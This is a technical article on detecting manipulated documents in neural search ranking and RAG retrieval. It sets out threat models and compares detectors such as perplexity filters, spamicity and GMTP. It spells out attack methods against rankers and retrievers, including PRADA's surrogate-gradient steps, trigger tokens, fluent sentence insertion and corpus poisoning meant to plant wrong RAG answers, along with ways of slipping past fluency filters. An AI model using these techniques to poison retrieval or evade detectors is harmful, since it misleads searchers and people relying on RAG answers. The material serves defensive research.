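# Detecting manipulated documents in neural search ranking under white-box, gray-box and black-box attacks

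## How documents are manipulated to rank higher, and what detection adds

Search engines rank documents by how relevant they seem to a query, and most people look only at the top results. Publishers therefore have a reason to edit their pages for the ranking rather than for the reader. Neural ranking models, which are neural networks that score a document's relevance, now do much of this ranking. They handle paraphrase well, but as with other neural networks, a change that a reader would hardly notice can greatly alter their output.

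A manipulated document is one written or edited to rank higher than its content merits. Detection means finding such documents before they reach the searcher. Increasingly, the searcher is an AI system that looks up documents and writes an answer from them (retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG), so a manipulated document can also distort the answer.

### The search pipeline

An accurate ranking model is too slow to run on millions of documents for every query, so search usually has two stages. The first stage cuts the collection to a short list of perhaps 100 or 1,000 candidates. The traditional tool is BM25, a formula that gives higher scores to documents containing the exact words of the query. The neural alternative is a dense retriever, which turns queries and documents into vectors (long lists of numbers) and returns the documents whose vectors are closest to the query's.

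In the second stage, a re-ranker improves the order of the short list. It processes the query and one candidate together, so it can compare each word of the query with each word of the candidate. An LLM ranker does the same job with a large language model, which takes a list of candidates and returns them in order.

*Robust Neural Information Retrieval*, a survey by Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), describes both stages with one function: f(q, d) = g(ψ(q), φ(d), η(q, d)). Here ψ extracts features from the query, φ from the document, and η from the two as a pair, and g combines these features into a score. A dense retriever usually has no η, so it can compute document vectors in advance. An attacker targeting a re-ranker has to raise a document that is already on the short list, while one targeting a dense retriever has to get the document onto that list.

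The final ranking is usually measured by mean reciprocal rank (MRR), which is one divided by the position of the first relevant document, averaged over all queries. Suppose the relevant documents for three queries are at positions 1, 2 and 4. The reciprocals are 1, 0.5 and 0.25, so the MRR is 0.583. If a manipulated document takes the top position for the first query and pushes the relevant one down to second, the MRR falls to 0.417. A detector that removes the manipulated document brings the MRR back to 0.583. But if it also removes the relevant document for the second query, that query scores zero and the MRR returns to 0.417, so one false alarm can cancel the benefit of one correct detection.

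Researchers often report MRR@10, which counts a query as zero when no relevant document makes the top ten. Chen, He and colleagues (2023), in *Defense of Adversarial Ranking Attack in Text Retrieval*, found that a re-ranker's MRR@10 fell from 0.39 to 0.36 with at most three manipulated documents per query on MS MARCO, a public collection of about 8.8 million passages. Because MRR@10 is averaged over queries, an attacker can succeed on one lucrative query without changing it.

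### Kinds of edit and the traces they leave

The oldest trick is keyword stuffing, and it still moves neural rankers. The survey by Liu and colleagues nevertheless treats it as a minor threat, because spam filters catch it easily. Newer attacks look for an edit p that makes the following quantity as large as possible:

K − rank(q, d ⊕ p) + λ · Sim(d, d ⊕ p)

The first part grows as the edited document d ⊕ p climbs into the top K results for query q. The second part grows as the edited text stays closer to the original, and λ sets how much the attacker values that similarity. A detector relies on the trade-off between the two, because edits that raise the rank but make the text less natural may leave a trace.

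**Synonym substitution** replaces a few words with near-synonyms that the ranker scores higher. PRADA, the method that most later work uses for comparison, relies on a surrogate model trained to imitate a ranker that the attacker cannot inspect. It uses the surrogate's gradients to find the words that matter most, then replaces them. Words chosen for their effect on a score often fit badly in their sentences, so the likely traces are grammatical errors and high perplexity (a measure of how poorly a language model predicts the text). Fewer substitutions leave fewer traces, and *One Word is Enough* (2026) reports success rates of around 50% from a single-word edit, with the text still more than 97% similar to the original.

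**Trigger tokens** are short strings that an attacker inserts, usually at the start of the document, where rankers are most sensitive. The PAT attack, from *Order-Disorder* (2022), trains an imitation of the ranker, then searches for triggers that score well and still read fairly smoothly. Some triggers work on many documents. The survey describes a small set of recurring words with this property, and an attack on certain rankers that adds prompts such as the single word "true". The signs of inserted triggers are an opening that does not fit the text below it and, for shared triggers, the same odd words on unrelated pages.

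**Inserted fluent sentences.** The IDEM attack has a language model write sentences that connect the query to the document, tries them at different positions, and keeps the most effective and coherent result. *EMPRA* (Bigdeli, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2024) generates its sentences by shifting sentence vectors towards text related to the query. *Led to Mislead* (Bigdeli, Khosrojerdi and colleagues, 2026) introduces CRAFT, which trains a large language model on examples of successful insertions. The original text stays intact and the new sentence is grammatical, so a fluency test has little to detect. In CRAFT's most selective training set, insertion raised average perplexity only from 37.6 to 41.9 for the easier targets, and from 55.8 to 73.1 for the harder ones. The inserted sentence may still match the query more closely than the surrounding text does. Its position may also be a clue. Among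 the harder targets, 62.7% of documents with the sentence at the very start reached the top ten, compared with 27% to 41% when it was in the third position or later.

**Whole-document rewriting by an LLM.** *Attack-in-the-Chain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) takes documents that already rank above the target as anchors, has a language model use them to rewrite the target step by step, and checks the ranking at each step. A detector can measure how far the text has drifted from the original only if the operator has kept an earlier copy. The repeated ranking checks could also show up in the ranker's query logs. *Adversarial Attacks against Neural Ranking Models via In-Context Learning* (2025) describes FSAP, which leaves no original to compare against because it shows a language model a few examples and has it write new harmful documents in the style of human ones. Against LLM rankers,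 the strongest rewrites seem to be those with the best arguments, and *SCI-Defense* (2026) builds a detector on the premise that the argument itself is a sign of manipulation.

An attacker can target a dense retriever through corpus poisoning, which means adding passages to a collection so that the retriever returns them for chosen queries. *RAGPart & RAGMask* (2025) describes two methods. An attacker with the retriever's weights uses gradients to pick tokens that bring the passage's embedding closer to the query's, and an attacker without them puts the query itself into the passage. Token-by-token optimization tends to produce strings that no person would write. A copied query is a weaker clue, since an honest page of frequently asked questions looks much the same. Passages planted to change a RAG system's answer may also repeat each other. *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora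 via Token Influence Attribution* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) sets out to detect an attack that plants five passages per question, all supporting the same wrong answer.

Some of these edits move a document much further up the ranking than others. In *Led to Mislead*, Bigdeli and colleagues ran seven attacks on the same two groups of MS MARCO target documents, one easier to promote and one much harder. The table gives the percentage of target documents that reached the top ten.

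| Attack | Kind of edit | Re-ranker, easier targets | Re-ranker, harder targets | LLM ranker, easier targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRADA | synonyms | 1.2 | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| PAT | trigger | 1.4 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| Brittle-BERT | trigger | 12.9 | 4.2 | 0.6 |
| IDEM | fluent sentence | 32.1 | 8.3 | 9.6 |
| EMPRA | fluent sentence | 43.5 | 10.7 | 13.5 |
| Attack-in-the-Chain | LLM rewriting | 34.5 | 12.2 | 15.9 |
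| CRAFT | fluent sentence | 44.5 | 22.2 | 19.0 |

The figures come from the paper that introduced CRAFT, so CRAFT's lead over its nearest rivals deserves some caution. Triggers can also still work. On a different set of queries, from the TREC 2019 evaluation, Brittle-BERT put 42.1% of the easier targets into the top ten. On MS MARCO, however, word swaps and triggers were the least effective attacks, and they also leave the most obvious marks in the text. A filter that catches only clumsy writing would therefore mostly catch attacks that were failing anyway. The LLM ranker was harder to fool than the re-ranker, but fluent insertions and rewrites worked on it too.

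### Detection and defences that change the ranker

A detector gives each document a suspicion score at inference time (while the system is in use) and flags any that pass a threshold, without changing the ranker. Chen and colleagues place their detector between the two stages, where it discards suspicious documents from BM25's candidates before the re-ranker orders the rest. The check can also come earlier. *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (2026), a survey of attacks and defences for RAG, includes "corpus sanitization", which suppresses poisoned or low-authority content before the system selects its evidence.

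The other defences leave the documents alone and make the ranker harder to fool.

Adversarial training adds manipulated documents to the ranker's training data so that it learns to score them properly. It works best on attacks that resemble the training examples, and it tends to reduce accuracy somewhat on ordinary queries. Perturbation-invariant adversarial training (PIAT) is a version designed to make the ranker robust with less loss of accuracy.

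Certified robustness methods try to prove that a ranker is top-K robust for a query, meaning that no document ranked below position K can enter the top K through any edit of a stated size. CertDR, the first such method for neural rankers, averages scores over many randomly altered copies of a document, but it assumes that the defender knows which synonyms the attacker will use. *RobustMask* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) drops this assumption. It masks words at random, compares documents in pairs over many masked copies, and combines the results by vote. It could certify more than 20% of the candidates in the top ten against edits to as much as 30% of the text, while lowering MRR@10 by 1% to 2%. However, the guarantee is based on the number of changed words, so it does not cover documents written from scratch.

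Model editing is the newest approach. In *Stop Hardening Everything*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compare a ranker's internal activity on clean and manipulated versions of 500 documents, identify the 128 neurons that contribute most to the damage from manipulation, and adjust only those. The repair took 0.4 hours, compared with 15 hours for PIAT.

The same paper compares most of these methods on one re-ranker, monoBERT. The first three columns of figures are for an attack the defender had prepared for, and the last is for a different, unseen attack. MRR is on a scale of 0 to 100, and an attack succeeds if the document rises in the ranking at all.

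| Defence | MRR, clean | MRR, attacked | Attack success, known attack (%) | Attack success, new attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.3 | 30.2 | 95.3 | 98.5 |
| CertDR | 32.1 | 28.4 | 59.2 | 68.8 |
| Adversarial training | 37.5 | 32.3 | 58.2 | 67.5 |
| PIAT | 38.6 | 35.4 | 48.3 | 59.1 |
| Neuron editing | 38.8 | 36.5 | 39.2 | 47.6 |

CertDR reduced the number of successful attacks, but it lost so much accuracy that it ranked documents worse under attack than the undefended model did. Neuron editing did best, but nearly half of the new attacks still raised their documents' rankings. Liu and colleagues also warn that new weaknesses may appear once an attacker adapts to the repaired model.

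Detection can therefore help, and it has some practical advantages. A company that rents its ranker can't retrain or edit it, but it can filter the documents that go in. A detector also flags a particular document, which an operator can inspect, remove or trace to its publisher, while a hardened ranker just scores the document lower and nobody learns that an attack took place. The drawback, as in the MRR example, is that a detector that discards what it flags will sometimes remove a legitimate page entirely, whereas a ranking error usually only misplaces it.

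*RAGuard* (2026) combines the two by retraining the dense retriever on synthetic poisoned documents, then adding an inference-time filter that needs no labelled examples.

### How much work there is on detection

By most accounts, there has been little research on detecting manipulated documents. Chen and colleagues called detection "inadequately explored" in 2023 and presented their own benchmark as the first investigation of defence against ranking attacks, which is a little strong, since CertDR dates from 2022. A year later, the survey by Liu and colleagues made detection one of three branches of defence, next to empirical defences such as adversarial training and certified robustness. The detection branch consists only of a perplexity filter by Song and colleagues, grammar checks, and the classifiers from the Chen benchmark. The journal version of the survey, Liu et al. (2025), lists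 the same few papers. When Liu and colleagues introduced RobustMask in December 2025, they still found "relatively few studies" of defences for text ranking.

RAG has a separate literature, where researchers make a similar complaint. Chen and colleagues wrote in June 2026 that dedicated detection of poisoning "remains relatively underexplored" compared with other defences. They name four earlier systems: RevPRAG, which looks for unusual activations inside the language model; RAGForensics, which traces a bad answer to its source; RAGMask, which masks tokens; and a 2025 system that shares the name RAGuard and relies partly on perplexity. Research has sped up in 2026, and *SCI-Defense* describes a detector already running in a commercial product.

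No published source seems to claim that detection is well studied across white-box attacks (where the attacker has the ranker's weights), gray-box attacks (partial knowledge) and black-box attacks (query access at most). The closest is a sentence in both versions of the survey, which says that "much work" has gone into training robust models or identifying adversarial examples in advance. That sentence covers two activities, and for the second the survey cites only the handful of papers above. Its scheme of attacks also has no gray-box category. The coverage it reports is patchy, since Song and colleagues built their perplexity filter alongside an attack that needs white-box access, while all three attacks in the Chen benchmark are black-box.

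Research on detection looks much more common if it includes the tests in attack papers, which routinely run detectors on their own output to show that it is stealthy. The survey lists spam scores, grammar checkers, perplexity and human judges as standard measures of how natural an attack looks. FSAP reports the share of its documents that pass a detector, and CRAFT describes its insertions as largely imperceptible to detection mechanisms and spam filters. Even the grammar checks in the survey's detection branch come from two attack papers, which used them as stealth tests. With all these tests included, spam scores and perplexity are among the most heavily used tools in the field, but very few papers propose or benchmark a detector for re-rankers.

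The smaller count is the better guide for somebody choosing a detector. A stealth test is useful for ruling out a defence, since a perplexity filter that misses an attack is a poor defence against that attack. But average perplexity or an average number of grammar errors comes with no threshold or false-positive rate (the share of unmanipulated documents that a detector flags), and it doesn't show how removing the flagged documents would change the ranking. The people running the test also want the detector to fail, so they have little reason to tune it or try a stronger one. Chen and colleagues similarly judged the spam and grammar tools in earlier attack papers to be inadequate support for building real countermeasures.

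## Stating the threat setting: what the attacker knows and what the defender can see

How well a detector scores depends heavily on the attacker it faces. Papers usually describe that attacker with one of three labels, which go by how much the attacker knows about the ranker. Bigdeli and colleagues define all three in the paper that introduced EMPRA:

- In a **white-box** attack, the attacker has full access to the ranker's training data, architecture, settings and other details.
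- In a **gray-box** attack, the attacker has part of this information.
- In a **black-box** attack, the attacker has none of it, and can typically only submit queries and look at the results.

White-box access matters mostly because an attacker with the weights can compute gradients, which show how a small change to the text would change the score. *BERT Rankers are Brittle* (Wang, Lyu and Anand, 2022) adds a few placeholder tokens to a document and computes the gradient of its relevance score, Φ(q, d), with respect to each placeholder's vector x. Replacing the placeholder with a word whose vector is v should change the score by roughly (v − x) · ∇ₓΦ(q, d). The attack tries the words with the best estimates and repeats until the score stops improving. For short passages ranked below position 50, three tokens chosen this way were enough, on average, to reach the top three.

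### What authors mean by gray-box

Authors agree fairly well on white-box, but gray-box has no settled meaning. The only example in the EMPRA paper is user reviews and ratings on sites like Amazon, which are data about products rather than facts about a model. Elsewhere the label covers at least four other kinds of access:

- **Some of the weights.** *Investigating Privacy Attacks in the Gray-Box Setting to Enhance Collaborative Learning Schemes* (2024), which isn't about search, gives the attacker some layers of a neural network and hides the rest.
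- **Public facts about the architecture.** *AESOP* (2026), also from outside search, combines these with gradients from a similar model.
- **Detailed outputs.** *Retrieved But Not Reliable* applies the label to attackers who can get a text's vector from an embedding service, or the probabilities that a language model assigns to words.
- **Some of the data.** In *On Detecting Data Pollution Attacks On Recommender Systems Using Sequential GANs* (2020), the attacker knows part of the data distribution and nothing about the recommender. *Joint-GCG* (2025) uses "gray-box" for an attacker who can add documents to a collection but doesn't control all of it.

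*Joint-GCG* also calls an attack gray-box if the attacker prepares it on a surrogate model and then plants the result in the real system. Most papers on ranking attacks call that black-box.

The choice of label can hide how similar two attacks are in practice. *TROPT* (2026) describes poisoning attacks on two dense retrievers, one with public weights and one that OpenAI offers only through an API. In each case the attacker added ten passages to a collection of about eight million, and the success rate for queries about Harry Potter was 72% to 76%. The attack on OpenAI's model is black-box because the weights are secret, but under the survey's usage it would be gray-box because the API returns vectors.

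For ranking, the term gray-box is most useful when it means that the attacker knows something about the ranker itself, such as its architecture or training data, but not its weights. Researchers who use the term still have to say which part the attacker knows.

### Black-box attackers who see scores, ranks or nothing

*PRADA* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) divides black-box attacks into score-based and decision-based. A score-based attacker sees each document's relevance score, so even an edit that leaves the order unchanged gives some feedback. A decision-based attacker sees only positions, often just those near the top of the list, and learns nothing until the edited document overtakes another. Most attacks on re-rankers assume the decision-based case, since commercial search engines show the order of results but not their scores.

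Some attackers never query the target. *Defending Against Knowledge Poisoning Attacks During Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) uses "black-box" only for this stricter case, in which the attacker has neither the retriever's parameters nor direct query access. In *ToxicRAG* (2026), the attacker writes one document per target question without knowing which embedding model the victim uses. The paper describes this setting as black-box but "not as knowledge-free", because the attacker knows the question, chooses the wrong answer in advance, and checks the document on a separate language model.

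CRAFT falls somewhere in between. Bigdeli and colleagues query the target while training their text generator, which then writes new insertions with no further access. Query logs are less help against CRAFT and ToxicRAG than against an attack that tests every edit, because CRAFT's queries come earlier and may concern other documents, and ToxicRAG sends none.

### How a surrogate model replaces the missing gradients

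A black-box attacker can use a surrogate model's gradients in place of the ranker's. In PRADA, Wu and colleagues do this in six steps:

1. **Collect rankings.** The attacker submits a large set of queries to the target and saves the top 100 results for each.
2. **Train the surrogate.** The top result counts as relevant and the others as irrelevant. The attacker trains a BERT model on these labels with a loss of max(0, 1 − s⁺ + s⁻), where s⁺ is the surrogate's score for the relevant document and s⁻ its score for an irrelevant one. If the scores are 2.0 and 1.5, the loss is 0.5. It reaches zero once the relevant document leads by at least 1.
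3. **Find the important words.** The attacker applies the same kind of loss to the document to be promoted, with the rest of the list as its competitors. The words with the largest gradients have the most influence on the surrogate's ranking. PRADA keeps the top 50 tokens in a full document, or 20 in a short passage.
4. **Move their vectors.** Three gradient steps shift the vectors of these words in the direction that should improve the ranking. The result is a set of points that usually don't correspond to real words.
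5. **Choose synonyms.** For each word, the attacker lists close synonyms and picks the one whose vector is most similar to the shifted vector.
6. **Check with the real ranker.** The attacker submits the edited document and keeps the swap only if the document's rank improves, then moves on to the next word.

On MS MARCO documents, PRADA improved the rank of 96.7% of its targets while changing about 4% of the words. Wu and colleagues then replaced or removed parts of the method to see how much each contributed. The success rate was 94.7% with random shifts in place of the gradient steps and 86.1% with a random choice of words. It dropped to 39.6% without the final replacement stage, which covers both the synonym rule and the check with the real ranker.

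Those results suggest that gradients help PRADA less than its design implies, and that the repeated checks may account for much of its success. The measure also favours checking, because a one-place rise counts as a success and step 6 keeps every swap that produces one.

This checking takes many queries. In Attack-in-the-Chain, Liu and colleagues counted an average of 218 queries to the target for PRADA, about 75 for PAT and 72 for IDEM. Their attack needed 25, because a language model plans the edits and there is no surrogate to train.

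### Attacks without a trained surrogate

The EMPRA paper separates surrogate-aware attacks, which train an imitation of the target ranker, from surrogate-agnostic ones, which use a generic ranker trained on public data. Bigdeli and colleagues ran five attacks both ways against the same re-ranker. They trained their surrogate on the target's rankings for 6,837 queries, and it was nearly as accurate as the target, with an MRR@10 of 37.0 against 39.5 on a scale of 0 to 100. The generic ranker scored 21.0. They also tried two attacks that use no ranker. One pastes the query at the start of the document, and the other uses GPT-4 to rewrite the document for the query. The table shows the percentage of the easier target documents that reached the top ten.

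| Attack | Trained surrogate | Generic ranker | No ranker |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRADA | 3.5 | 1.9 | – |
| PAT | 30.6 | 2.7 | – |
| Brittle-BERT | 81.3 | 43.4 | – |
| IDEM | 87.4 | 65.3 | – |
| EMPRA | 95.6 | 74.3 | – |
| Query pasted at the start | – | – | 86.9 |
| GPT-4 rewrite | – | – | 65.0 |

Attacks that search for trigger tokens lost the most effectiveness when they had to use the generic ranker. Fluent insertions lost less, presumably because most rankers score a sentence highly if it addresses the query. A poor surrogate was of little use. EMPRA reached 83.1% with a surrogate trained on only 200 queries and 85.2% with the best generic model. An attacker with no access to any ranker could beat nearly every other attack by pasting the query into the document, although a pasted query is easy to spot.

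The same attacks did much worse in the later CRAFT paper, so the gaps between the columns are more informative than the percentages. Brittle-BERT also shows that the same method can be white-box or black-box. Wang and colleagues presented this token search as a white-box attack in *BERT Rankers are Brittle*, but it becomes a black-box attack when run on a surrogate's gradients.

### How much white-box access adds

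*Topic-oriented Adversarial Attacks against Black-box Neural Ranking Models* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compared the two settings directly. It introduced TARA, the task of promoting one document for a group of queries on the same topic, such as "hiking shoe" and "shoes for running". Each group had 20 queries on MS MARCO and about six on ClueWeb09, a collection of web pages. The target documents started near position 100.

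Liu and colleagues' attack uses reinforcement learning to choose either a short trigger or a series of synonym swaps, with a reward when the document overtakes its competitors in a surrogate model's ranking. For the white-box version, they used the same model as surrogate and target and changed nothing else.

| Collection and edit | Rose for every query, black-box (%) | Rose for every query, white-box (%) | Places gained, black-box | Places gained, white-box |
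|---|---|---|---|---|
| MS MARCO, trigger | 48.6 | 49.8 | 36.7 | 37.2 |
| MS MARCO, synonyms | 40.1 | 40.8 | 27.8 | 28.4 |
| ClueWeb09, trigger | 70.0 | 69.5 | 32.1 | 32.2 |
| ClueWeb09, synonyms | 56.4 | 56.2 | 26.5 | 26.5 |

White-box access added at most about one percentage point, and on ClueWeb09 the black-box attack had a very slightly higher success rate. Liu and colleagues conclude that the surrogate imitated the target well enough to replace it. But the conditions favored imitation. Both models were versions of BERT, so the attacker had in effect guessed the architecture, and the surrogate's MRR@10 was 35.4, compared with 38.6 for the target.

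Results for dense retrievers are very different when the attacker skips the imitation step. *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers* (2026) reports white-box attacks on eight retrievers, using 50 planted passages. On Contriever, a widely used open model, a planted passage reached the top 20 for 89% to 99% of queries, depending on the collection. The researchers then tested the passages made for each retriever on all the others, and every success rate was below 1%. In *Reproducing HotFlip for Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Dense Retrieval* (2025), Li, Eustratiadis and Kanoulas had already found that most such transfers succeeded 0.0% of the time. They suspect that the passages depend too closely on how one model represents its tokens.

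Attacks do sometimes transfer to other models. *SilentRetrieval* (2026) reports that passages optimized against one retriever reached the top ten in an average of 64.7% of cases across five others. The difference between white-box and black-box access therefore seems to depend on how closely the attacker's model resembles the target, and on whether the edits exploit quirks of one model or features that raise rankings in most models.

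### What this means for a defender who plans by access level

The TARA results suggest that anyone who can collect enough of a re-ranker's rankings may be able to train a good surrogate, so keeping its weights secret does not justify preparing only for weak attackers. Limiting the number of queries could make a surrogate harder to train, but would not affect attackers who send none.

*Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks* (2025) takes the opposite approach and tests only against white-box attacks, assuming that a detector that stops the strongest attacker will stop the rest. *Defending Against Knowledge Poisoning Attacks* covers both settings. It justifies the white-box one by noting that many retrievers are public and citing Kerckhoffs's principle, the rule that a system should stay secure even if its design is known.

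White-box tests are a sensible way to measure how much damage a ranker could suffer, but they can be misleading for a detector, because the attacks that use the most knowledge of the ranker are often the easiest to spot. The white-box passages in *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers* are strings of word fragments in several languages. In the EMPRA experiment, the easier target documents had an average perplexity of 37.3 before modification. Brittle-BERT raised this to 107.9 and GPT-4's rewrites to 49.0, while EMPRA's fluent insertions lowered it to 34.4. A fluency filter tested only on gradient-built text would look much more effective than it is. For LLM rankers, the GEO-Bench benchmark compares attacks at different levels of access.

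### Four questions behind the three labels

The terms white-box, gray-box and black-box describe what the attacker knows about the ranker. Readers need three more facts to judge a detector, but papers often leave these unstated or treat them as part of the same label.

A Threat setting should state what the attacker knows about the ranker: its weights, architecture, training data, vectors, scores, ranks or nothing. It should also state how many queries the attacker may send. *Retrieved But Not Reliable* points out that in a RAG system the collection, the retriever and the language model are separate targets, and an attacker may know one well and the others not at all. The attacker's knowledge of searchers' queries matters too. *GASLITEing the Retrieval* (2024) distinguishes attackers who know all the queries they are targeting, those who know only what kind of queries to expect, and those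 who know almost nothing about them.

**What does the attacker know about the detector?** Many attacks favor natural text, which prepares them for filters in general but doesn't target a particular one. In the TARA study, this preference lowered the share of trigger attacks that raised rankings for every query from 55.8% to 48.6%, and the share caught by a spam filter on its strictest setting from 54.5% to 38.3%. An adaptive attacker optimizes against the detector itself, which doesn't require any knowledge of the ranker. For example, if the detector measures perplexity with GPT-2, which is public, an attacker who has never queried the ranker can still compute the detector's score.

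Detectors differ in how much access to the ranker they need. Some read only the text. Others need ranks, vectors or gradients, which a company that rents its ranker may not be able to get. Ranks alone can be useful, because manipulated documents tend to climb suddenly. Liu and colleagues simulated a search engine that treated any document rising more than 20 places as suspicious and retrained its ranker to push such documents down. The average gain from their trigger attack fell from 36.7 places to 17.4. For a cruder attack, which inserted query words once and never adapted, it fell from 32.6 to 7.2. Because the defence included retraining, these figures don't show how well the 20-place rule works as a detector. They also don't show how many legitimate pages it would flag.

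**Which attacks were used to develop the detector?** A classifier trained on PRADA documents may detect PRADA and little else. Even a detector with no trained parameters may be tuned to particular attacks if its designers used them to set the threshold. The best evidence comes from tests on attacks that were used neither to train the detector nor to set its threshold.

### One attacker, two detectors

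Suppose a RAG system answers questions from a public wiki. An attacker submits questions, sees which passages the system returns and in what order, and trains a surrogate model on the results. The attacker uses the surrogate's gradients to choose three words and inserts them into an ordinary 200-word page. This is a decision-based black-box attack by the usual definition.

The operator is considering two detectors. One is a perplexity filter, which scores each page with GPT-2 and flags the least fluent pages. The other is GMTP, from *Safeguarding RAG Pipelines with GMTP* (2025). It uses the retriever to find the words that contribute most to the similarity between query and document, then hides those words and has a language model estimate how likely each one is in its position. Very low probabilities suggest that someone added the words to influence the retriever. In this example, the operator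 sets the perplexity filter's threshold using only unmanipulated pages, and GMTP's threshold using some manipulated passages built with gradients.

| Question | Perplexity filter | GMTP |
|---|---|---|
| What does the attacker know about the ranker? | Ranks only | Ranks only |
| What could the attacker know about the detector? | Its exact scores, by running GPT-2; only the threshold is hidden | Approximate scores, using the surrogate |
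| What access does the detector have to the ranker? | None | The weights, to compute gradients |
| Which attacks did the detector see in training? | None | Gradient-built passages |

The black-box label covers only the top row, which is the one row where the two detectors have the same answer.

The other rows affect what happens to the page. Perplexity is the exponential of the average surprise per word, where a word's surprise is the negative logarithm of its probability. Say the honest page has a perplexity of 37.3 and each of the three inserted words has a probability of 1 in 100,000. Ignoring any effect on neighbouring words, the whole page's perplexity rises only to about 42, which is well within the range of ordinary writing, so the filter would probably let it through. GMTP has a better chance of catching it, because it checks the few words that most affect the retriever's score and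 doesn't average them with the other 200.

GMTP could lose this advantage in other settings. If the attacker wrote a fluent sentence about the query, its most important words might be quite likely in context, and GMTP could miss it too. An operator who could reach the retriever only through an API couldn't compute the gradients GMTP needs. If the attacker recognized the retriever as an unmodified copy of Contriever, they could compute those gradients exactly. The perplexity filter would be no more exposed than before, because its scores were never secret.

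### A form for detection papers

| Question | What to record | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1. What does the attacker know about the ranker? | Weights, architecture, training data, vectors, scores, ranks or nothing; number of queries allowed; which searches the attacker can predict | |
| 2. What does the attacker know about the detector? | Nothing, the general type, its scores, or a full copy; whether the attack optimizes against it | |
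| 3. What access does the detector have to the ranker? | Text only, ranks, scores, vectors, gradients or internal activity | |
| 4. Which attacks did the detector see in training? | Attacks used for training; attacks used to set the threshold; attacks kept for testing only | |

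## Screening text for spam terms, low fluency and bad grammar

The simplest detectors examine only a document's text and need no access to the ranker or examples of past attacks. Researchers who study ranking attacks mostly use three kinds: keyword-stuffing scores, fluency measures, and grammar tests.

### Spamicity

Zhou, Pei and Tang (2008), in *A spamicity approach to web spam detection*, proposed scoring each page by how likely it is to be spam. Unlike the classifiers of the time, the method needs no training, and operators can set their own threshold. Zhou and Pei (2009), in *OSD*, built these scores into a system called Online Spam Detection.

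The system scores links and words separately. The link score is aimed at site owners who create extra pages just to link to their main one. Attacks on neural rankers change only the text, so researchers test them with the word score. It is "utility-based", which roughly means that a page looks suspicious when its words do unusually well at matching certain keywords. A simplified version, which is not the exact OSD formula, shows the principle:

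S(d) = Σₜ wₜ · nₜ / (N · w_max)

Here nₜ is the number of times keyword t appears in document d, wₜ is a weight that is higher for rarer words, N is the number of words in the document, and w_max is the largest weight. The score reaches 1 only if the document consists entirely of its highest-weighted keyword.

Suppose equally weighted keywords appear six times in a 300-word page, giving a score of 6/300, or 0.02. An attacker who overwrites 38 other words with keywords raises the score to 44/300, or about 0.15. An attacker who instead replaces 12 other words with synonyms that aren't keywords leaves the score at 0.02. A threshold of 0.08 would catch the first attacker and miss the second.

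The result of screening for spam terms depends on the choice of keywords. A system that checks pages at search time can use the query's words, but one that checks them earlier has to infer which searches a page is targeting, for example from its most distinctive words. Legitimate pages can also score highly, since a glossary entry or a product page may repeat the name of its subject in every sentence.

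### Perplexity and its threshold

The surprise of word i, usually called its loss, is ℓᵢ = −log P(wᵢ | w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁), where P is the language model's probability for the word given the words before it. For a document of N words, perplexity is

PPL(d) = exp((ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓ_N) / N)

An average loss of 3.0 gives a perplexity of about 20, which is the uncertainty of a choice between 20 equally likely tokens (words or parts of words). Attack papers usually use GPT-2 to calculate perplexity.

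The detector flags a document if PPL(d) > τ. To choose τ, the operator can score a sample of honest pages and take the value that only 1% of them exceed. The false-positive rate will then be about 1% if later honest pages resemble the sample.

Screening by fluency is difficult because honest text varies a lot. In the EMPRA paper, Bigdeli and colleagues report an average perplexity of 37.3 for the unedited passages that were easier to promote and 50.5 for the harder ones. After a PAT attack, the easier group averaged 50.9. By this measure, manipulated passages from the easier group were on average about as fluent as unedited passages from the harder group, so no single perplexity threshold would separate them well.

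### How a long document hides a short trigger

As in the wiki example, ordinary text can dilute a strange phrase. Take a 300-token page in which 290 tokens have an average loss of 3.0 and a 10-token trigger has an average loss of 9.0. The average for the page is

(290 × 3.0 + 10 × 9.0) / 300 = 3.2

and the perplexity is e^3.2, or 24.5. A clean page with an average loss of 3.0 has a perplexity of 20.1. The trigger on its own has a perplexity of e^9.0, or about 8,100, but it makes up only a thirtieth of the page.

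A trigger stands out less in a longer document. Wu and colleagues report average lengths of 58 words for MS MARCO passages and 1,129 words for full documents in the related document collection. The table shows the same losses applied to texts of those lengths, counting each word as one token.

| Length of edited page | Perplexity without trigger | Perplexity with trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 58 tokens | 20.1 | 56.5 |
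| 300 tokens | 20.1 | 24.5 |
| 1,129 tokens | 20.1 | 21.2 |

Most published perplexity results for ranking attacks come from short passages, so they probably overstate how well perplexity would detect attacks on full web pages. Chen, He and colleagues (2023), who introduced IDEM in *Towards Imperceptible Document Manipulations against Neural Ranking Models*, list as a limitation that they tested only passages and that real documents could be much longer.

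### Windowed perplexity

The remedy is to measure perplexity over short stretches of text and keep the highest value. For a window of k tokens, the score is

W(d) = maxᵢ exp((ℓᵢ + ℓᵢ₊₁ + … + ℓᵢ₊ₖ₋₁) / k)

With k = 10, the window covering the trigger scores about 8,100, regardless of the page's length. The operator can also use the score to decide where on the page to look.

The windows should overlap, each starting one token after the last, so that one of them contains the whole trigger. If they sit end to end, the trigger may be split across two of them, with five tokens in each. Both windows then have an average loss of 6.0 and a perplexity of about 400. Window size also matters, since a 50-token window containing the same trigger would have a perplexity of only 67. An operator who doesn't know how long the triggers will be can run several sizes.

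Checking each window separately causes more false alarms, because an unmanipulated page has many chances to cross the threshold. A 300-token page contains 30 separate 10-token windows. If each unmanipulated window has a 1 in 1,000 chance of crossing, and the windows are independent, about 3% of unmanipulated pages will be falsely flagged. For 1,129-token pages, the rate is about 11%. Keeping the rate to 1% for 300-token pages would require a threshold that only about 1 in 3,000 unmanipulated windows exceeds, and a higher threshold misses more triggers.

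The average loss is also noisier over short windows. If the losses of individual tokens vary independently with a standard deviation of 3.0, their average has a standard deviation of 0.95 over 10 tokens and 0.17 over 300. The trigger still stands out much more in its own window, where it raises the average loss by 6.0, or about six standard deviations. It raises the average for the whole page by 0.2, or just over one standard deviation.

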